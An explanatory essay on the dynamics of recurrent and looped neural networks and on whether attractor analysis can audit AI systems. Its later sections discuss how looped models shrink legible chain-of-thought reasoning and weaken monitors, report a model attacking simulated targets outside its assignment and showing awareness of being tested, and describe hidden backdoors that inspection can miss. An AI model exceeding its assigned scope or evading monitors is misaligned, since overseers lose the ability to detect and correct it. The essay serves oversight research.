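The easiest way to prove that all the attractors have been found is to show that the network's update map is a *contraction*. A map is a contraction if, under a single fixed norm (a way of measuring distance), every step reduces the distance between any two states to at most a fraction $L < 1$ of what it was. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a map has exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory converges to it.

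Whether a matrix shrinks every deviation depends on the norm. The non-normal matrix $J$ from the earlier example, with 0.5 twice on its diagonal and 10 in the upper right corner, can stretch a deviation tenfold in one step. If we multiply the second coordinate by 100 when measuring length, the same matrix shrinks every deviation to at most 56% of its length. Any matrix with a spectral radius below 1 has a norm in which it shrinks every deviation.

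For a nonlinear network, deviations have to shrink in the same norm at every state, and a spectral radius below 1 everywhere doesn't ensure that. Both $J$ and its transpose have only the eigenvalue 0.5, but applying them in turn multiplies some deviations by about 100 every two steps. Deviations from a trajectory that passes through regions with different Jacobians can grow in the same way. Hannagan's use of Banach's theorem therefore applies only in some neighborhood of each fixed point.

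A standard tanh network has exactly one attractor, a fixed point, under each constant input if the largest singular value of its recurrent weight matrix is below 1. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so this condition makes the network a contraction over the whole phase space. A computer can check the condition for thousands of units. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, used a related condition to build image classifiers that have exactly one equilibrium for each input.

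A network with only one attractor per input can't store a bit after the input has gone. Labovich adds that a contracting loop gives the same final output for every input if it receives its input only once. Even with repeated input, too much contraction can make the answer wrong. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a looped puzzle solver with adjustable input strength. At a strength of 0.1, the repeated update did not converge. At the trained value of 0.47, the solver reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of the puzzles. Above 0.7, it quickly reached a unique fixed point that no longer solved the puzzle.

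### A bound on part of the loop

Contraction has to hold for the full map, including its nonlinear part. The stability analysis in *Parcae* (2026) covers only the linear part of a looped model. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, tested how much that analysis guarantees in a small variant of the Parcae model. At each pass, the loop keeps a fraction $a$ of the old state and adds a nonlinear update $f$.

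Normalisation keeps the size of $f$ from exceeding some number $B$. If $a$ is below 1, the state therefore can't remain larger than $B/(1-a)$ in the long run, and at least one fixed point must exist. But the state might not converge, and there may be several fixed points, as in the earlier one-variable loop with two attractors.

Between 17% and 29% of models with random weights and $a = 0.9$ had not settled after 20,000 passes, with the highest share at the largest width, 256. Their states stayed bounded, as the theory predicts, but kept moving. In all 285 settled models that Buehlmaier analysed, the spectral radius was below 1 and the largest singular value was above 1, so the fixed points were locally stable but the loop was not a contraction in Euclidean distance.

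Convergence doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. Buehlmaier trained a model to copy a symbol across a sequence using eight passes. The model answered correctly only when the number of passes was close to eight, and it no longer gave the correct answer by the time it reached its fixed point.

### Proofs for networks with several attractors

A Lyapunov function can prove that every state in a region leads to the same attractor. For the one-bit memory without input, $x(t+1) = \tanh(2x(t))$, the function $V(x) = (x - 0.9575)^2$ falls at each step for every positive $x$ other than 0.9575, so all positive states lead to the upper attractor. Its mirror image, $(x + 0.9575)^2$, proves that all negative states lead to the lower attractor. The only remaining state, zero, is an unstable fixed point, so the unit has exactly two attractors.

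Finding such a function by hand is rarely possible for a trained network. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a second neural network to act as $V$. A solver then searched the region for a state where $V$ fails to fall. They added any such state to the training data and tried again. The certificate was valid once the solver proved that no such state existed. Their largest example, a model of a hovering ducted fan, had six variables. The solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and it must leave out a small area around the fixed point because its numerical accuracy is limited. A network with several attractors also needs a certificate for each one and a proof that the regions leave no gaps where another attractor could lie.

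*Morse graphs* can handle several attractors at once. The method divides a bounded region of phase space into boxes and draws an arrow from each box to every box that its states might enter in one step. For the one-bit memory, five boxes are enough to show how this works:

| Box | Where one step can lead |
|---|---|
| A: −1 to −0.6 | A |
| B: −0.6 to −0.2 | A, B |
| C: −0.2 to 0.2 | B, C, D |
| D: 0.2 to 0.6 | D, E |
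| E: 0.6 to 1 | E |

Boxes that can lead back to themselves, directly or through others, might contain long-run motion. The Morse graph shows groups of these boxes and the routes between them. No route leaves A or E, so each must contain an attractor. Box C contains the unstable fixed point. No trajectory stays in B or D, which appear in the graph only because some of their states take more than one step to leave. With smaller boxes, such false positives occur only near the real fixed points.

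If the computer rounds outward so that the arrows include every possible transition between boxes, this method can't miss an attractor inside the region, whether it is a point, a cycle or a chaotic set, though it may merge two that lie close together. The amount of computation again depends on the number of variables, since dividing each axis into five gives about $10^{70}$ boxes for 100 units.

In *MORALS*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by compressing the state with a neural network and then building the graph in the compressed space. They applied the method to a humanoid robot with 67 variables and a robotic hand with 96. However, the method loses the guarantee, because compression can put states with different futures in the same box.

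For piecewise-linear networks, the largest exact search described earlier covered a rank-2 network of 128 units, with at most 8,257 regions to check, but it is complete only for fixed points. A cycle of two states can pass through any pair of regions, which gives about 68 million cases, and a cycle of three gives more than 500 billion. No upper limit on cycle length is known in advance.

### Predicting an attractor that nobody has visited

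A model fitted to recordings can sometimes reveal attractors that the recordings never approached. In *Model-free inference of unseen attractors* (2021), Röhm, Gauthier and Fischer trained a reservoir computer on a system with several attractors, a four-dimensional extension of the Lorenz system. In some cases, a single noisy trajectory was enough for the trained model to reproduce attractors that the trajectory had not visited.

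Lopez Garcia and Rivero Jimenez (2020), in *Phase space learning with neural networks*, report a similar success with changed inputs. They trained a network on one trajectory of the Duffing oscillator, in which friction brings a particle to rest in one of two wells, and added a periodic force to the trained model. As they increased the force, the model became chaotic at about the same strength as the real system, near 0.3, although its training data included neither forcing nor chaos.

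Such predictions depend on the model's assumptions about regions without data. Suppose all the recordings of the one-bit memory come from positive states. The rules $\tanh(2x)$ and $\tanh(2|x|)$ fit these recordings equally well, no matter how many there are. But the first rule has a second attractor at −0.9575, while the second sends every negative state to the positive attractor.

Lopez Garcia and Rivero Jimenez helped their network by setting the size of its last hidden layer to the number of polynomial terms in the true equations. Zhang and Cornelius (2023), in *Catch-22s of reservoir computing*, tested how much such knowledge of the equations matters by predicting which magnet a pendulum would end up at. When they built the exact form of the magnetic force into the model, it reconstructed the intricate basins from very little data. A slight error in that form could reduce its predictions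 to chance. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, prove more broadly that without suitable assumptions about the form of the equations, a model trained in one basin will generally not learn the dynamics in another.

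## Could a description of its dynamics serve as an audit of a learned system?

An audit lets people rely on a system they didn't build. It has to give them a claim about the system's behavior, the range of inputs the claim covers, evidence a third party can reproduce, and a way to notice when the claim stops holding.

A network with one unit can meet all four requirements. Let its rule be

$$x(t+1) = \tanh(0.8x(t) + b),$$

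where $b$ is a constant input. The slope never exceeds 0.8, so each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most 80% of what it was. Two states between −1 and 1 are at most 2 apart, so after $N$ steps the state is within $2 \times 0.8^N$ of the unit's only stable state. The claim is therefore that the unit settles to within 0.001 in 35 steps, and it covers every constant input and every start between −1 and 1. A third party can repeat the proof after reading a single weight. The claim also comes with an alarm. If the state ever moves more than 80% as far as it did in the previous step, the weight or the input must have changed.

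With a weight of 2, as in the one-bit memory, no value of $N$ works for all inputs. Kim's settling-time law gives about 190 steps to escape the ghost when the input is 0.0001 above the fold, and about 1,900 when it is 0.000001 above. An audit would have to exclude a band of inputs around each fold, and someone would have to check that the real inputs stay outside those bands.

Repeatable evidence is already a point of dispute for AI companies. The nonprofit METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up research there. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that critics said the study lacked rigor, and attributes this largely to Anthropic's redactions to the public version. The post's author works at OpenAI, a competitor, but any outsider would still have difficulty checking the result.

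### Why written reasoning may no longer be enough

Much of the current evidence about how AI models reason is text. A model can get only so far in a single step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading this text, called the chain of thought, was one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

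A loop adds depth without adding text, so a looped model may have less need to write out its reasoning. The question of how to audit such a model became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reports that part of Astra's architecture is a looped transformer (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

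OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect unwanted behavior. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model answered questions about what Astra had done after seeing only its chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or the full record. Astra scored below Sol on the chain of thought and on the full record at most lengths, but above Sol on actions and outputs alone.

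Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. The gap largely closed in several tests when both models wrote more, but it remained in two others. Without written reasoning, Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models could.

It is unclear how much of this the loop explains. OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture had not caused Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but that is a narrower question than how much reasoning never appears in the text. A later OpenAI study compared models from GPT-5 to Astra and, according to Inc. Russia, linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and savings in computation, as well as to greater capability. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors, so the researchers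 treat such control as only an indirect sign of risk.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, and its system card lists monitoring internal activity as one option. Dynamical analysis also uses internal activity, but nearly every result on trained networks so far has depended on access to the weights or to full recordings. Pachocki has promised more details of Astra's architecture, but outsiders can't compute the network's Jacobian from a description of its architecture alone.

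### Three claims of increasing difficulty

What dynamical analysis can offer an auditor depends heavily on the claim:

| Claim | What the analysis can supply now | Size of system | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It settles within N steps" | A proof if the update is a contraction, otherwise measured settling times | Proofs for thousands of units, measurements for language models with a few billion parameters | A proof for a language model in use, and evidence that the settled answer is right |
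| "It has only these stable outcomes for this input range" | A proof for contractions and for very small systems, otherwise a bound from random starts | Proofs for a handful of variables, or for the fixed points alone of a 128-unit network of rank 2 | Coverage of all inputs, and of cycles and chaos in larger networks |
| "It pursues no aim other than the stated one" | Tests of a mechanism that researchers already suspect | Edits to single concepts in looped models with a few billion parameters | A definition of an aim in terms of states, and a way to rule out aims that nobody suspects |

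A builder can make the claim about settling trivially true by stopping the loop after $N$ steps. Ouro normally stops after four loops, although its state never settles. The useful claim is that the state has come close to a fixed point, which an auditor might try to check by measuring how far the state still moves. If the update is a contraction with factor $L$, the distance to the fixed point is at most the size of the next movement divided by $1 - L$, or five times that movement when $L = 0.8$.

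If $L$ is unknown, a small movement does little to show that the state is near an attractor. The state of the one-bit memory barely moves as it passes the ghost, even though its only attractor is then 1.7 away.

Even whether a system settles can depend on its inputs. A long system prompt made Huginn's tokens about seven times as likely not to settle, so an audit that used only the questions, without that prompt, would have badly underestimated how often this happens.

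One calculation can check the claim about stable outcomes for a range of inputs to the one-bit memory. For a constant input $b$, its fixed points satisfy $b = \text{artanh}(x) - 2x$, and the number of solutions changes only at $b \approx \pm 0.533$. The unit therefore has exactly two stable states for every constant input between −0.5 and 0.5. In a larger network, the auditor has to search again for each input or treat the inputs as extra variables, which makes an exhaustive search even harder.

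Language models don't have an input range in this sense. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and in a model that receives its input on every pass, each prompt defines its own map. The auditor can only sample prompts, and a sampling bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way. If users send a different mix of prompts or the company retrains the model, the bound no longer holds. Retraining can matter a lot, since Kim's looped transformers fell into four different phases even among models with perfect accuracy on the same task.

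A more basic problem is that the loop's stable state determines only the next token. The model then adds that token to the text and starts again. An agent that works for hours is a much larger dynamical system, whose state includes the text so far, the files it has changed and whatever has happened outside the computer. Even a complete list of the loop's fixed points would not show what such an agent might do.

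### Can dynamics rule out a hidden aim?

A claim about a system's aims has to hold for every input, including those nobody thought to test. The system card for Astra shows how much a small change in the input can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access.

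Low rates of misbehavior are hard to interpret too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for its tests, and it judged that the low rates it measured were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI later added to the card a similar warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

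Internal evidence could help where a system's behavior is ambiguous, but finding an attractor doesn't show that the system has a goal. A pendulum with friction has an attractor but no goal, and an agent might pursue a goal through a long series of transient states without its internal state settling. To identify a goal from the dynamics, researchers would first have to specify which states count as pursuing it, and they can't get that mapping from states to meanings from the dynamics alone.

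Researchers can test a suspected mechanism by intervening, as Wang and Reid did when they swapped concepts inside Ouro. Such an experiment can provide evidence that the mechanism affects the answer, but not that it is the only one.

A description of a learned system's dynamics can miss a planted behavior. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes a face-recognition network that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. Such a behavior can stay hidden until an input triggers it. In a recurrent network, the triggering input would select a different map, so a search for attractors under ordinary inputs could be complete and still miss the behavior. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that for some kinds of model no efficient inspection can detect certain planted behaviors.

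### Are readable neurons more complete?

The main alternative is to look inside the network for meaningful parts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had believed. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into a single neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, which cats' faces and car fronts share.

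He reports similar results for language models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives his preliminary figures for the model Qwen3-32B. Of the units he counted, which he calls neuron poles, about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons he had interpreted in 2023, but the blog thezvi warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The older figure came from GPT-2 XL, for which Hindustan Times reports a new estimate of about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons.

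Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that readable neurons can guarantee a complete picture. In a fanciful example, a neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and larger groups add further combinations.

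Cammarata responds to the problem of scale by arguing that explanations constrain each other, so the work gets easier as more neurons are explained, as in a crossword. These constraints plausibly help find errors in the explanations, but an auditor can't use them to determine when the explanations are complete, and the neurons that remain unexplained may not be harmless.

In one respect, dynamical analysis is better than neuron descriptions at establishing completeness. Researchers can sometimes prove that a list of attractors includes all of them, but there is no comparable test for a list of neuron descriptions. A contraction proof also covers every possible state, and therefore every combination of neuron activity.

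But such a proof shows only that the state settles, while Nanda worries about what the network does with a combination. Nobody has either kind of proof for large language models, so both methods rely on samples. Neuron descriptions at least give the auditor something to look for, which convergence alone does not. Huginn's states converge reliably, yet it got Italy's old currency wrong.

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning without special tools or access to the weights, and it can span hours of work, which neither a neuron nor a fixed point does. It is also the least complete of the three records, because the model can leave things out. A reasonable audit would use the text to find out what an agent was trying to do, then use internal evidence to test whether the text is true.

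### Designing a network for its auditors

Builders can make some claims easier to prove by restricting the network in advance. The restriction may reduce performance, and only a few studies have measured by how much.

Contraction gives the strongest guarantee, but it limits memory. Each step keeps at most a fraction $L$ of the difference that an earlier input made. With $L = 0.8$, at most about $10^{-17}$ of the difference made by the first word of a 175-word review would remain at the end. Keeping 37% of that difference requires an $L$ of at least 0.9943, and the proof then guarantees settling to within 0.001 only after about 1,330 steps, compared with 35 for $L = 0.8$. A looped model that receives its whole input again on every pass can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to store the input.

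Too much contraction can make the answer wrong, as it did for the puzzle solver in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*. A milder approach is to penalise the spectral radius during training, which Yang and colleagues did without losing peak accuracy. Their penalty uses an estimate of the radius at the states visited during training, so it improves stability but does not prove that the system is stable.

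An explicit equilibrium lets a third party check individual answers with little compute. To test whether $z$ is a model's fixed point for the input $x$, they can apply the map once and measure how far $z$ moves, without repeating the whole search. The effect of this design on accuracy varies. The Attractor Models gained accuracy at predicting text, but the smaller of their two puzzle solvers did clearly worse than an existing looped model of the same size. The check doesn't cover the backbone that proposes the answer, which does most of the computation in the language models.

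Almost-linear networks come closest to allowing a complete search. A network with three ReLUs has at most eight linear regions, so an auditor can find every isolated cycle of up to five states under a constant input by solving one set of linear equations for each possible sequence of regions, of which there are at most 37,448. Longer cycles and chaotic attractors would still need other methods. The known drawback of Tamura and Tanaka's method is that it requires extra training, and they tested it only on chaotic systems and small memories, which are very different from language tasks.

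If a machine's dynamics normally lower an energy function, auditors could monitor that energy. If it rises by more than noise can explain, then either something outside is driving the machine or its connections no longer match the design. Gemo and colleagues' oscillators lower such an energy only in simulation and only while the coupling is weak.

The clearest measured drawback is that Pasqualetti and Guo's attention with an energy function predicted text worse than standard attention, even with 32-dimensional oscillators. Its guarantee covers only how each oscillator settles, so a language model built this way would have this drawback throughout and still need a separate audit of everything else.

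Commercial pressure favours models that are harder to monitor. Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones in some studies with 50% to 90% less computing power. Earlier OpenAI research, summarised by Inc. Russia, found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, and a company that answers millions of requests pays for the extra computation on each one.
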